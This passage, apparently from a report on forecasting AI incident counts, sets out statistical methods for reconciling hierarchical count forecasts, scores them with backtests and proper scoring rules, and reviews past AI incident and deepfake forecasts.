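where p₁ and p₂ are the cells' base forecasts, p_T is the separate forecast for the total, and Z is the sum of these products over every a and b. Corani and colleagues derive this from a generalised form of Bayes' rule. The cell forecasts are the prior, and the total's forecast is uncertain evidence about their sum.

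Suppose two cells have independent Poisson forecasts with means of 0.2 and 1.0, and a separate model gives a Poisson forecast with a mean of 3 for the total. The sum of the cells then has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2. Conditioning multiplies the two probabilities of each total and rescales the results. (The last row of the table combines several totals, each multiplied separately.)

| Total | According to the cells | According to the total's model | After conditioning |
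|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 36.1% | 14.9% | 38.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 22.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 22.4% | 13.7% |
| 4 or more | 3.4% | 35.3% | 3.6% |

The reconciled total has a mean of 1.62, and the cell means rise to 0.27 and 1.35. The chance of at least one incident in the smaller cell rises from 18% to 24%. Weighted least squares, using the forecasts as variances, would give similar means (1.71 for the total, 0.29 and 1.43 for the cells) but no probabilities.

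Both cells rise by 35%, so the second still has five times as many expected incidents as the first. The total's forecast depends only on a + b. Given the number of incidents, each one belongs to the first cell with probability 0.2 / 1.2 = 1/6, whatever the total's model predicts. Under these assumptions, forecasting the total helps estimate the overall level but not how incidents are divided between the cells. In the incident grid, a higher forecast for the total would raise the expected counts in all 320 cells by the same percentage. A forecast for health care would be more informative, because it would change the expected counts in the 32 health care cells relative to the others.

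With more than a few cells, the probabilities have to come from simulation. A common method is importance sampling:

1. Draw a count for each cell from its base forecast and add the counts up.
2. Weight the draw by the probability that the total's model gives to that sum.
3. Resample the draws in proportion to their weights.

In the example, a draw with three incidents gets 4.5 times the weight of a draw with none. Every draw is coherent because its total is the sum of its own cells.

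#### Unequal uncertainty

The one-to-five split survives because both cells are Poisson. Corani, Azzimonti and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule*, worked out the same update for normal distributions, where the means equal MinT's. If the errors are independent, each cell's change depends on its variance:

change in cell i = gap × vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + v_T)

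Suppose two cells each have a forecast of 5. One is Poisson, with a variance of 5, and the other is negative binomial with α = 0.5, so its variance is 17.5. The total has a variance of 13 and a forecast of 13, which is 3 more than the sum of the cell forecasts. The formula raises the cells to 5.4 and 6.5. The total now changes the split between the cells, but only because one forecast was less certain, and that cell may be no more dangerous than the other.

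This rule can fail at very low counts. In the Poisson example, if the smaller cell's forecast becomes negative binomial, with the same mean of 0.2 but twice the variance, its reconciled mean falls from 0.27 to 0.25 instead of rising. The extra variance comes from rare months with many incidents, and the total's forecast makes four or more incidents in that cell less likely.

#### Dependence

Correlated errors spread the adjustment more widely. If the errors in the two cells with forecasts of 5 have a correlation of 0.5, the second forecast still rises by 1.48, but the first rises by 0.65 instead of 0.42, because evidence that the second was too low now suggests that the first was too.

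Ignoring dependence between cells causes larger errors in a large grid. Suppose the 320 cell forecasts add up to 500 incidents a year, and a separate model predicts a total of 700 with a standard deviation of 100. Conditioning on that prediction barely changes the total, to about 510, if the cells are treated as independent, but raises it to about 600 if they share the 20% shock from the joint-model example.

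Conditioning on independent cells can fail outright in very large hierarchies. Zambon and colleagues describe an earlier version of the method that builds each subtotal's distribution by adding independent cells. This distribution is so narrow that samples from the subtotal's own forecast fall outside it, and the software failed on both of their retail datasets.

The total's forecast is also unlikely to be independent of the errors in the cells, because the same future incidents count towards both. If the total's model predicts a mean of 1.2, the sum of the two small cells' means, the forecasts already agree, but conditioning still lowers the mean to 0.90 and the variance from 1.2 to 0.62. At higher counts the mean barely changes, but the variance still halves. For a total of 41.7 incidents a month, a 90% range after conditioning would contain the actual count only about three-quarters of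 the time if incidents follow the Poisson forecast.

Corani and colleagues recognised this problem for normal distributions. A special event that raises most series makes the cell values high and the forecast of the total too low. Their full method includes a term for this correlation and gave more accurate probabilistic forecasts than a version without it. The later method for counts assumes independence, which may help explain why they found its prediction intervals sometimes too short.

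### Discrete reconciliation

Conditioning discards all the probability on outcomes where the cells don't add up to the total. In one of Corani and colleagues' examples, two cells can each have zero or one incident, and each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. The forecast for the total is 50% for zero, 20% for one and 30% for two. The outcomes that add up have a combined probability of 30%, so conditioning discards the other 70%.

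Zhang and colleagues instead move that probability to coherent outcomes. For example, the outcome with no incident in the first cell, one in the second and a total of zero has a probability of 12.5%. Changing the second cell to zero or the total to one makes it coherent. A set of weights determines how much of the 12.5% goes to each of the two resulting outcomes.

The forecaster learns the weights from past data, making a forecast at each date using only earlier observations and comparing it with what happened. An optimiser then finds the weights with the lowest average Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the actual outcome. Each weight must lie between zero and one, and the weights for each starting outcome must sum to one. To keep the problem manageable, probability can move only to the nearest coherent outcomes, and outcomes that already add up keep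 their probability.

Because the weights are trained on joint outcomes, they can partly correct for dependence that the base forecasts leave out. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two simulated series with positively correlated shocks. Their method's Brier score for the whole hierarchy was 2.3% lower than that of bottom-up forecasts, which treat the cells as independent. The score for the total improved by 3.8%, while the scores for the two cells got slightly worse. But they trained the weights in each simulation on 300 past forecasts, which would take 25 years to collect from monthly incident data.

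### Top-down splitting and tilting

Probabilistic top-down methods keep the total's distribution and randomly split each possible total among the cells. In the Poisson example, a simulated month with three incidents has a 58% chance of having none in the smaller cell. The total's mean stays at 3, and the cells' means are 0.5 and 2.5.

Zambon and colleagues apply this to large hierarchies. They forecast a small set of high-level series, reconcile those with a normal method and draw whole-number samples from the result. To split one product group with 416 items, they first divide the items into two sets of 208. For each sampled total, they choose a split at random, using a joint distribution fitted to the two sets' past sales. They repeat this within each set until they reach single items. At each split, a copula, which links separate distributions into a joint one, captures how the two sets'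 sales have moved together. Adding up the items gives coherent forecasts at every level.

A different approach convolves the cells' forecast distributions to get the distribution of their sum, usually assuming the cells are independent. Exponential tilting then multiplies the probability of each total s by e^(γs) and rescales the results to sum to 1, choosing γ so that the mean matches the forecast made directly for the total. *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (Comiskey, 2026) combines the two steps and leaves the cell forecasts unchanged.

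In the Poisson example, convolution gives a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2. Tilting turns it into a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, which is the original forecast for the total. The cell means still add up to 1.2. Comiskey calls the result coherent, but it can't be, because the mean of a total must equal the sum of its cells' means. Applying the same tilt to the cells would multiply their means by 2.5 and give the top-down answer.

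| Method | Mean total | Mean, first cell | Mean, second cell | Chance that the total is zero | Chance of an incident in the first cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 30% | 18% |
| Conditioning | 1.62 | 0.27 | 1.35 | 11% | 24% |
| Top-down | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5% | 39% |
| Tilting the total only | 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5% | 18% |

Under each of the first three methods, the second cell has five times the risk of the first. Their estimates of the absolute level of risk differ by a factor of 2.5, so choosing a method means deciding how far to trust the model for the total.

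### Tests on real counts

#### Car parts, syphilis and hospital patients

Corani and colleagues reconciled monthly counts with totals for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months. They held back the last year of each series to compare conditioning with a reconciliation method based on normal distributions. The table uses a score for the whole predictive distribution. Improvement is the difference between the two methods' errors divided by their average, so 0.51 means an error about 40% lower.

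| Data | Series | Improvement over the normal method | Improvement over the base forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-part sales | 219 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| US syphilis cases | 53 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Hospital patients | 135 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The hospital counts were high enough for their distributions to be nearly symmetrical, so a normal distribution fitted them well. The incident grid's total is also high enough for this, so a special method for counts would probably add little there.

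For car parts, the improvement over the base forecasts was 0.20 for single months and 0.96 for whole years. The totals therefore improved more, as in the theoretical results for MinT.

#### Washington crime and Walmart sales

Zhang and colleagues reconciled weekly crime counts from 231 districts of Washington, D.C., with four-week totals. They also used daily sales from the M5 data for 665 products that never sold more than four units a day in any store, with stores as the cells and states as the totals. The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

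| Method | Crime, whole hierarchy | Crime, single weeks | Sales, whole hierarchy | Sales, single stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 73.73 | 34.34 | 62.74 | 23.97 |
| Bottom-up | 67.75 | 34.34 | 55.87 | 23.97 |
| Top-down | 68.18 | 34.73 | 56.02 | 23.90 |
| Discrete reconciliation | 67.85 | 34.25 | 55.63 | 23.83 |
| Past frequencies | 68.69 | 34.54 | 55.64 | 23.82 |

The base forecasts do badly on the whole hierarchy because they give probability to impossible outcomes. Bottom-up forecasting, which adds up the cells, removes most of that penalty. Compared with bottom-up, the trained weights made the crime forecasts 0.15% worse and the sales forecasts 0.4% better. For sales, the trained weights were in practice no better than the frequencies of past outcomes, which need no model.

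#### Pasta sales

Damato and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes one reconciliation test, on daily sales of 118 pasta products from four brands. The test compares importance sampling with mixed conditioning, which treats the cells as counts and the totals as normally distributed. Both methods start from the same base forecasts, and the scores measure the error at a given quantile.

| Method | 50% quantile | 75% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
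|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 0.421 | 0.433 | 0.138 | 0.052 |
| Importance sampling | 0.413 | 0.419 | 0.139 | 0.057 |
| Mixed conditioning | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.142 | 0.060 |
| MinT, from other base forecasts | 0.510 | 0.572 | 0.158 | 0.058 |

Conditioning improved the middle of the distribution by 2% to 3% but made the 99.5% quantile 10% to 15% worse, and that quantile matters most for forecasting unusually bad months. Conditioning may make distributions too narrow, which would explain the loss, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

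MinT's poor result is weak evidence about reconciliation. It started from exponential smoothing forecasts for every product, which scored 0.510 at the 50% quantile both before and after reconciliation.

#### Large retail hierarchies

Zambon and colleagues tested their top-down method on sales data from M5, a 2020 forecasting competition, and from Favorita, an Ecuadorian supermarket chain with 161,480 combinations of store and item. The method would have ranked 11th of 892 teams in M5. For single items in single stores, its error was lower than that of using past sales as the forecast, by 13% on M5 and by 3% on Favorita, which had only 227 days of training data.

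Zambon and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which divided expected sales among the products, gave each product its own negative binomial or Poisson distribution, and added up independent draws. Its error on M5 was 12% larger than the top-down method's for single items but about 30% larger on average across all levels. They attribute the difference to the independent draws. Replacing their own copula with independence made little difference on M5 but raised the average error on Favorita by 4.7%. They suggest that holidays and other known events already explained much of the dependence in the M5 data.

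#### Syphilis cases by state

Comiskey used weekly syphilis counts by US state and region and held back 26 weeks for testing. Convolution alone had five times the error of importance sampling for the national total. Adding tilting reduced the gap to 4%, and the two methods scored about equally across the whole hierarchy. But all the forecasts were Poisson, so the tilted totals had the same means as the original forecasts of the totals. The test mainly shows that those original forecasts were already about as good as the reconciled ones.

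In a second test, on the share of Australian infants who died, leaving the cells alone gave a much better national forecast than a version of MinT did, but its error across the whole hierarchy was seven times as large.

### Cost as the grid grows

Discrete reconciliation must list every possible outcome, so the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of cells and the highest count allowed in each. Zhang and colleagues report the time needed to train the weights once. The seven-cell simulation and the M5 test used a stepwise version that breaks the hierarchy into groups of three series.

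| Test | Cells | Highest count per cell | Outcomes that add up | Weights to fit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First simulation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 22 | 0.1 seconds |
| Second simulation | 7 | 1 | 128 | 1,312 | 1.6 seconds |
| Washington crime | 4 | 2 | 81 | 9,342 | 5 minutes |
| M5 sales | 4 | 4 | 625 | 25,420 | 26 minutes |

Discrete reconciliation could handle one uncommon type of harm split among three or four sectors, but the full incident grid has too many coherent outcomes. Even if each of its 320 cells could have at most one incident, there would be 2³²⁰ outcomes, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. Just ten sectors with counts from 0 to 12 would have about 138 billion.

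Conditioning doesn't need a list of outcomes, but its simulations become inefficient as the number of totals grows. Corani and colleagues needed two to three minutes to reconcile 12 months with their 16 totals. The incident grid has 175 subtotals and totals. If each one reduced the number of useful draws by just 10%, a million draws would leave less than one useful draw. In a tree, a sampler can avoid much of this loss by weighting each branch separately, but this is harder in the grid because its subtotals share cells.

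Top-down splitting scales best. Zambon and colleagues' method took about four minutes on a laptop for more than 40,000 M5 series and 17 minutes for Favorita. A grid of 495 series would need far less computation, so its accuracy would depend on the data rather than on computing power.

### How closely the test data resemble AI incidents

None of these tests used data as sparse as the incident grid, where a cell's months with incidents are eight months apart on average. Corani and colleagues excluded any series with an average interval of two months or more between nonzero counts. In the pasta data, only 24% of the daily values are zero. The Royal Air Force data in the same benchmark are much closer in sparsity to an incident cell, but Damato and colleagues forecast those series without reconciling them.

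Retail data also have much longer histories. The stepwise discrete method was trained on 730 daily forecasts for each product, while five years of incident data provide only 60 monthly counts. Incident records can also arrive years late, and the fraction of incidents reported can double when press coverage increases. Sales records don't have these problems. The Washington data are a little closer to incident records because they include only reported crimes.

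Zhang and colleagues also recorded any weekly crime count above two as two, which kept the number of possible outcomes small and affected less than 1% of the data. Doing the same with incident data would be risky, because the few periods with the highest counts might be the ones that matter most.

For the incident grid, a modified top-down method is the most practical of these options. A forecaster could predict quarterly counts for the total and the ten sectors, reconcile them, and simulate future sector counts. Most cells have too little history to fit splits as Zambon and colleagues do, so the forecaster could use the pooled rates from the gamma-Poisson model to divide each sector's incidents among its 32 cells. The simulation should also include shocks that affect several sectors at once. This method ignores separate forecasts for model families, so a forecaster with good evidence about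 one family, such as a new release that millions of people are about to use, would have to change the splits directly.

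## AI incident forecasts made so far and how to score them

The reconciliation methods described so far have been tested on tourism, sales and disease data, where past forecasts are plentiful, but there are very few past forecasts of AI incidents. Two sets show the progress so far. A hackathon in November 2025 produced forecasts of yearly incident totals to 2030, and Abraham and colleagues published forecasts of monthly deepfake counts in 2026.

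### Yearly totals to 2030

The winning team at the hackathon forecast how many incidents the AI Incident Database would hold for each year from 2025 to 2030. It then split each total among seven types of risk. This is a top-down method, so a trend within one type of risk can't change the total.

The team forecast the total by fitting a Poisson regression to yearly counts, with more weight on recent years. It let the growth rate change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to rise faster, and removed dips so that the forecast never falls. It estimated each incident type's share with a second regression, which gives extra weight to types whose share has recently surged. It then mixed these estimates with historical shares and equal shares, which count for more in later years. Because 2025 was not over, the team also scaled up that year's partial count.

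Simulations were then run to estimate the uncertainty. Each one draws a total and a set of shares, then splits the total according to those shares so that the parts add up exactly. The table shows the medians.

| Type of risk | 2024, recorded | 2025 | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 83 | 76 | 118 | 691 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 92 | 419 |
| System safety and failures | 40 | 42 | 59 | 206 |
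| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 37 | 52 | 181 |
| Privacy and security | 12 | 30 | 40 | 123 |
| Human-computer interaction | 10 | 30 | 43 | 190 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 4 | 20 | 27 | 82 |
| Total | 215 | 302 | 438 | 1,902 |

The median total grows by about 45% a year. For 2026, the median total is 438, while the seven individual medians add up to 431. They differ because a sum of medians need not equal the median of the total, even when the seven parts add up to the total in every simulated future.

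The smallest categories have the largest proportional increases. Socioeconomic harms rise from 4 to 20 in one year, probably in part because of the equal shares. An equal one-seventh share of 302 incidents is 43, so even a small weight on equal shares adds several incidents to a category that had four.

The team gave a 90% range of 1,250 to 2,500 incidents for 2030 and described it as a six- to elevenfold increase, which is relative to the 2024 count of 215. Relative to the forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase is about four- to eightfold. Counts that high would strain the database. Recording 1,902 incidents in a year, which is within the range, would mean adding more than five a day, and the editors added about 1.4 a day in 2026. The team estimates that one person compiles half of the database's reports.

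### What the backtest shows

A backtest forecasts past years using only earlier data. The team backtested its model on three years and compared it with a naive rule, which multiplies the average of the previous three years by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded | Model | Model's error | Naive rule's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | About 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
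| Mean | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The naive rule was closer in two of the three years, and the model's lead comes entirely from 2024. The rule is also easy to beat when counts rise every year, because a three-year average lags behind. Assuming that the count grew at the same rate in 2024 as in 2023 would have given a forecast of 227, an error of 12, which is close to the model's 11.

Hindsight helped the model too. The team chose 2021 as the year growth changed after seeing the years that followed, and its rule against dips couldn't hurt accuracy in a test period when incidents rose every year. The team also trained the model on the 2025 version of the database, which included incidents added after the dates of the supposed forecasts.

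The 90% ranges have had no independent test. They contained two of the three yearly counts with an uncertainty setting of about 0.60. The team chose 0.686, at which they contained all three, so those years can't also show that the ranges are right. Even without tuning, three years would be weak evidence. If the years are independent, ranges that each have only a 70% chance of containing the count have a 0.7³ = 0.34 chance of containing all three. That chance falls below 5% only at nine out of nine.

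The widths of the forecast ranges are also odd. In the backtest, the ranges for one year ahead had an average width of about 1.7 times the count. The range for 2030 has a width of only 0.66 times its median, although a forecast five years ahead should be less certain.

The assumption that incident counts must grow is the one most likely to fail. In the team's data, privacy incidents fell from 14 to 12 between 2023 and 2024, and socioeconomic incidents fell from 5 to 4. The total could also fall if the editors lost funding or tightened their rules.

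### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The forecast of 302 was therefore 17% too low, even though most of the year was over when the team made it. Booth (2026) reported that incidents in the ten months to October had already passed the 2024 total.

The two sources give different figures for 2024, perhaps because the team used only incidents with a risk label. Comparing growth avoids most of this problem. The team forecast a 40% rise from 2024 to 2025, and the rise in Stanford HAI's figures was 55%.

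The count for 2025 has since grown. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton listed as new in May to July 2026, 91 happened in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 in earlier years, and four have no date. If the earlier count of 362 was based on event dates, the total for 2025 had reached at least 403 by the end of July, and the forecast was 25% too low.

The forecast of 438 for 2026 looks too low if incidents are counted by the date they were added to the AI Incident Database, which is gaining about 525 entries a year at its 2026 pace. But if only 61% of the year's entries are about events in 2026, as in the May to July batch, the database will end the year with about 320 entries for 2026 events. Late additions would then raise that figure through 2027 and beyond. Counting by event date suits a forecast of harm, and on that basis 438 is still plausible.

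### Three forecasts for deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues fitted three models to monthly deepfake incidents up to September 2025, after correcting for late reports, and projected the next 12 months. The first, ARIMA, predicts from recent values and its own recent forecast errors. The second, Prophet, is an open-source forecasting tool that extends the latest trend. The third, Gaussian process regression, fits a smooth curve that returns towards an average beyond the end of the data.

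| Model | Incidents a month | 95% range | Chance that the range contains a month's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | 98% |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | 83% |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | 78% |

The last column assumes that the model's average is exactly right and that incidents follow a Poisson distribution. Even under those assumptions, two of the ranges are too narrow for monthly counts. The negative binomial model that the researchers fitted to the same incidents allows far more variation than a Poisson model, so the real coverage would probably be even lower.

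The three forecasts are 31, 106 and 197 incidents over the year, and the ranges for the lowest and highest don't overlap. Abraham and colleagues take this disagreement to mean that uncertainty is large, and they recommend planning for several scenarios. They also give the average of the three, 9.3 incidents a month, as a central estimate. The average doesn't show the disagreement, so a better summary would keep all three possibilities. Weighting the models equally and giving each a Poisson distribution produces a 90% range of 1 to 21 incidents a month.

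The researchers chose among eight versions of ARIMA by how well each fitted past data, and they reported no backtest of the three models. Incidents since then allow a rough check. In Atherton's May to July list, 11 titles with an event date in May 2026 describe a fake image, video or voice of a real person. That is more than four times the Gaussian process forecast, and later additions can only raise the count. But six of the 11 came from the deliberate search for cases in Kosovo. Without them, May has five, which is within the Gaussian process range but outside the Prophet range. The researchers counted incidents using a language model's labels instead of titles, so the two counts may not cover the same events.

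Neither the hackathon team nor Abraham and colleagues used MinT or any method for reconciling counts. If anyone has applied these methods to AI incidents, the result isn't widely known. So it is an open question whether reconciliation helps with this kind of data, and finding out requires a careful backtest and suitable scores.

### Backtests on data vintages

A rolling backtest repeats the same exercise at many past dates. For AI incidents, each round should use the data vintage from its own date:

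1. Take the snapshot of the database from the forecast date, for example 1 January 2024.
2. Correct the latest months for late entries, using only delays visible in that snapshot.
3. Fit the models and forecast the next quarter and the next year.
4. Score the forecasts against a later snapshot, always taken the same length of time after the forecast period ends.
5. Move the forecast date forward by one quarter and repeat.

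The database has weekly snapshots going back to March 2021, so forecasters can do this now. Our World in Data updates its *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) yearly, so saved copies of the chart would also give a rough record of the data as it stood each year.

The fixed delay in step 4 matters because the incident count for a given year changes after it is published. A forecast of 380 incidents for 2025 would be 18 too high against the 362 published in April 2026, but 23 too low against the 403 implied by July.

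Other inputs must also be limited to what was available at the forecast date, so a model that forecasts from the start of 2024 can't use exposure figures published in 2025 or a change in trend that someone noticed later. Labels are harder. Relabelling every snapshot with one current language model keeps the categories consistent, but that model's training data may include later news about an incident, so its instructions should limit it to the text of the reports available at the time.

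One editorial decision can also change the result of a short backtest. The roundups list 101 new entries for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January, and 109 and 148 for the next two quarters. A rule that repeats the previous quarter's figure would have missed by 7, 1 and 39. At least 14 of the 148 entries came from the Kosovo search, so forecasters should report scores with and without entries from such searches.

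### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 20% of events given a 20% chance should happen, and about 90% of incident counts should fall within their 90% forecast ranges.

Coverage is a poor check for sparse cells because counts are whole numbers. In a cell with a mean of 0.13 incidents a month, a range of just zero contains 88% of the counts and a range of zero to one contains 99%, so no range contains exactly 90%. Checking the probabilities themselves is easier. If a model gives each of 320 cells a 12.2% chance of at least one incident next month, about 39 cells should have one. If 60 do, the probabilities were probably too low, or a shock hit many cells at once, and it takes many months to tell which.

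Calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. Suppose half the cells average 0.20 incidents a month and the other half 0.06. A model that predicts 0.13 for every cell would be nearly calibrated overall, but it couldn't help a hospital determine which half its product is in. Scores that evaluate the whole predicted distribution reward both calibration and the ability to tell cells apart.

### Scores for counts

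The hackathon backtest scored forecasts by absolute error. In sparse cells, a forecast of zero gets the best expected score on this measure, even though the true mean is higher. If monthly incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.13, a forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 0.13. A forecast of 0.13 misses by 0.13 in the 88% of months without an incident and by 0.87 or more in the rest, for an average of 0.23.

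Squared error avoids this because the mean minimises it, but it still scores only a single number. Three common scores use the forecast probabilities. All three are proper, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Lower is better in the versions used here.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the count that occurred:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of the actual count)

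Under the Poisson forecast with a mean of 0.13, a month with no incidents scores 0.13, a month with one scores 2.17, and a month with two scores 4.90. If the forecast gave the actual count a probability of zero, the score is infinite. This penalty is harsh, but ruling out an outcome that then happens is a serious mistake. A forecast that rules out any fall in incidents risks an infinite score every year.

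The Brier score, which Zhang and colleagues used for whole distributions, also works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a hospital's cell will have any incident this quarter. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so a 20% forecast scores 0.04 if there is no incident and 0.64 if there is one.

The ranked probability score covers the whole range of counts and gives credit for near misses:

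ranked probability score = sum over k of (F(k) − O(k))²

The ranked probability score is the sum of (F(k) − O(k))² over all counts k, where F(k) is the forecast probability of k or fewer incidents, and O(k) is 1 if the actual count was k or fewer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a sector has 10 incidents, and two forecasts each gave that count a 5% chance. One put the rest of its probability between 8 and 12, and the other put it between 0 and 2. The two get the same logarithmic score, but the first gets a much better ranked probability score.

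The table gives the expected scores of three forecasts for a cell whose true mean is 0.13.

| Forecast | Absolute error | Squared error | Logarithmic | Brier, any incident | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.130 | 0.147 | Infinite | 0.122 | 0.130 |
| Poisson, mean 0.13 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.401 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| Poisson, mean 0.26 | 0.327 | 0.147 | 0.441 | 0.119 | 0.127 |

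Every score except absolute error ranks the true distribution first, but the margins are small and single months vary a great deal. Showing with reasonable confidence that a mean of 0.13 beats one of 0.26 on the logarithmic score takes about 157 months of data, or 13 years, for one cell. One month of data from all 320 cells would be enough if the cells were independent, but they aren't, so the time needed is somewhere between one month and 13 years. Learning which method works best across all the cells is still much easier than learning which works best in one of them.

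Scores from different levels shouldn't be averaged directly, because the ranked probability score is in units of incidents and the grand total would dominate the average. Dividing each score by the naive rule's score for the same series puts the levels on a common scale. A ratio of 0.9 then means a 10% improvement over the naive rule at any level.

### Scoring joint forecasts

Scoring each series separately doesn't test whether a forecast captures the links between them. The energy score does this by comparing simulated futures with what happened across all the series at once:

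energy score = average distance from X to y − ½ × average distance from X to X′

Here y is the list of actual counts, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. Distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. The first term rewards draws close to the actual counts, and the second stops forecasters from gaining by making their ranges too narrow.

Suppose two cells each have a 50% chance of one incident, and a shared cause means that either both have one or neither does. A forecast that treats the cells as independent gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance and has an energy score of 0.43. A forecast that gives a 50% chance to both cells having an incident and 50% to neither having one scores 0.35. Both forecasts give each cell the same probability of an incident, so any score calculated cell by cell would rate them equally.

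In a large grid, a few series with high counts dominate the distances, and omitting a link between two sparse cells hardly changes the score. Dividing each series by its typical variation helps. Scoring the distribution of the total is another good check, because shared shocks widen that distribution even when they barely change the individual cells.

### A fair test of reconciliation

A test of reconciliation has to hold everything else constant, which the pasta benchmark didn't do for MinT. A test on AI incidents should apply every reconciliation method to the same base forecasts.

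| Entrant | How it works | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | Uses the counts of the past two years as the distribution | Whether any modelling is worthwhile |
| Base forecasts | A separate count model for every series | The starting point |
| Bottom-up | Adds up the same cell forecasts | The effect of coherence alone |
| Reconciled | Applies weighted least squares or conditioning to the same base forecasts | The effect of sharing information between levels |
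| Pooled Bayesian model | Forecasts all the cells jointly | Whether one model makes reconciliation unnecessary |

Weighted least squares produces only means, so each mean needs a count distribution around it before the method's probability forecasts can be scored. The bottom-up and reconciled forecasts should also use the same assumption about shared shocks. Otherwise, a better score might come from that assumption rather than from reconciliation.

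The 80-cell grid of sectors and model families, counted by quarter, is the finest the data could support, but it would still be sparse. The 98 incidents in 2022 averaged 0.3 per cell per quarter. Forecasting each quarter from the start of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, and scoring each forecast one year after its quarter ended, would give 15 rounds. The testers should publish separate scores for the total, sectors, model families and cells, because earlier tests on tourism and unemployment found gains at one level and losses at another.

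The testers should also compare methods by quarter, because one shock can affect all 80 cells, which then amount to a single piece of evidence. A method with no real advantage would beat its rival in at least 11 of 15 quarters about 6% of the time, and in at least 12 about 2% of the time, so nine wins would be very weak evidence that a reconciled forecast is better. The testers should choose the main score and the main comparison before running any tests, because with several methods, scores and levels, some method will come out ahead on some comparison by chance.

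A second test can use better data, from collision reports that companies must file by law. Abraham and colleagues sorted 793 such reports from California's DMV by company, and most came from Waymo and Cruise. At roughly ten reports a month, the total and company counts form a small hierarchy with far fewer zeros than the incident grid.

Cruise's suspension in October 2023 would be a hard case for any method. Suppose that a month later, the forecast for Cruise has fallen to 1 collision and the forecast for Waymo is 8, but the model for the total adjusts more slowly and predicts 13. If each forecast's variance is set equal to the forecast itself, reconciliation gives 10.6 for the total, 1.2 for Cruise and 9.5 for Waymo. This improves the total but raises Waymo's forecast because of Cruise's suspension. A test on the real reports would show how often such losses in accuracy outweigh the gains.

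The DMV reports can also show whether forecasts based on press records predict anything beyond press records. A tester could use past data to convert the press-based forecast into a forecast of collisions, then compare its score with that of a simple average of past collisions. The two series are only weakly correlated, so the press-based forecast would probably add little.

Most other sectors have no mandatory records. Abraham and colleagues recommend testing models on simulated incidents as well as observed ones. In a simulation, the tester sets the true incident rate and the fraction reported, and can check whether a method recovers the true rate or only predicts recorded incidents. The test's value depends on how realistic the simulated reporting is, but it can expose a method that fails even under favourable assumptions.

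Forecasters can still tune a backtest, knowingly or not, until it gives a good result, so they should also publish forecasts for 2027 before the year begins. Each forecast should give a probability for every possible count and state which edition of the editors' rules it uses, whether it counts incidents by event date or entry date, and the date of the snapshot that will be used to score it.

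## What totals hide about rare severe failures

A forecast of total incidents can score well for years and still miss a large change in severe incidents, because so few incidents are severe. Suppose a database records an average of 400 incidents a year, including one severe incident every two years. If severe incidents become twice as common, the expected total rises from 400 to 400.5. Under a Poisson model, the annual total typically varies by about 20 through chance alone, which is 40 times the increase. An analyst with only the totals would need about 25,000 years of data from before the change, and as many from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

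Tracking severe incidents in a separate series cuts this to about 47 years on each side. That is still too long to wait before acting, so forecasting severe failures also requires other kinds of evidence.

In an incident total, a court filing that misquotes a case counts as much as a death. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists events as different as a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of all of a company's code, and each would count as one incident. It also isn't always obvious which entries are serious. The AI Incident Database (2026) reviewed 108 new entries and observed that the most severe impacts often arise when AI outputs enter institutions such as courts and schools, where mistakes do a lot of damage and are slow to correct.

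### Falling averages

An overall incident rate can fall even while the rate in every sector rises. In an invented example with two sectors, the rate rises by 20% in both, but the overall rate falls because use grows only in the safer sector, which then makes up a larger share of total use.

| | Uses, year 1 | Incidents per million, year 1 | Uses, year 2 | Incidents per million, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
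| Sector X | 1 million | 100 | 1 million | 120 |
| Sector Y | 1 million | 10 | 9 million | 12 |
| Both | 2 million | 55 | 10 million | 22.8 |

The overall rate falls by 59% because sector Y's share of use grows from half to nine-tenths. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If X is surgery and Y is customer service, a reader who saw only the overall rate would infer progress while surgery was getting worse.

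Holding the mix of use fixed removes the effect. If the first year's uses had had the second year's incident rates, there would have been 120 + 12 = 132 incidents in 2 million uses, or 66 per million. That is 20% more than the original 55.

Total incident counts can also hide opposite trends among types of incident. While the AI Incident Database's total rose in 2025, reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell, according to Booth. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022.

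### Small risks and shared faults

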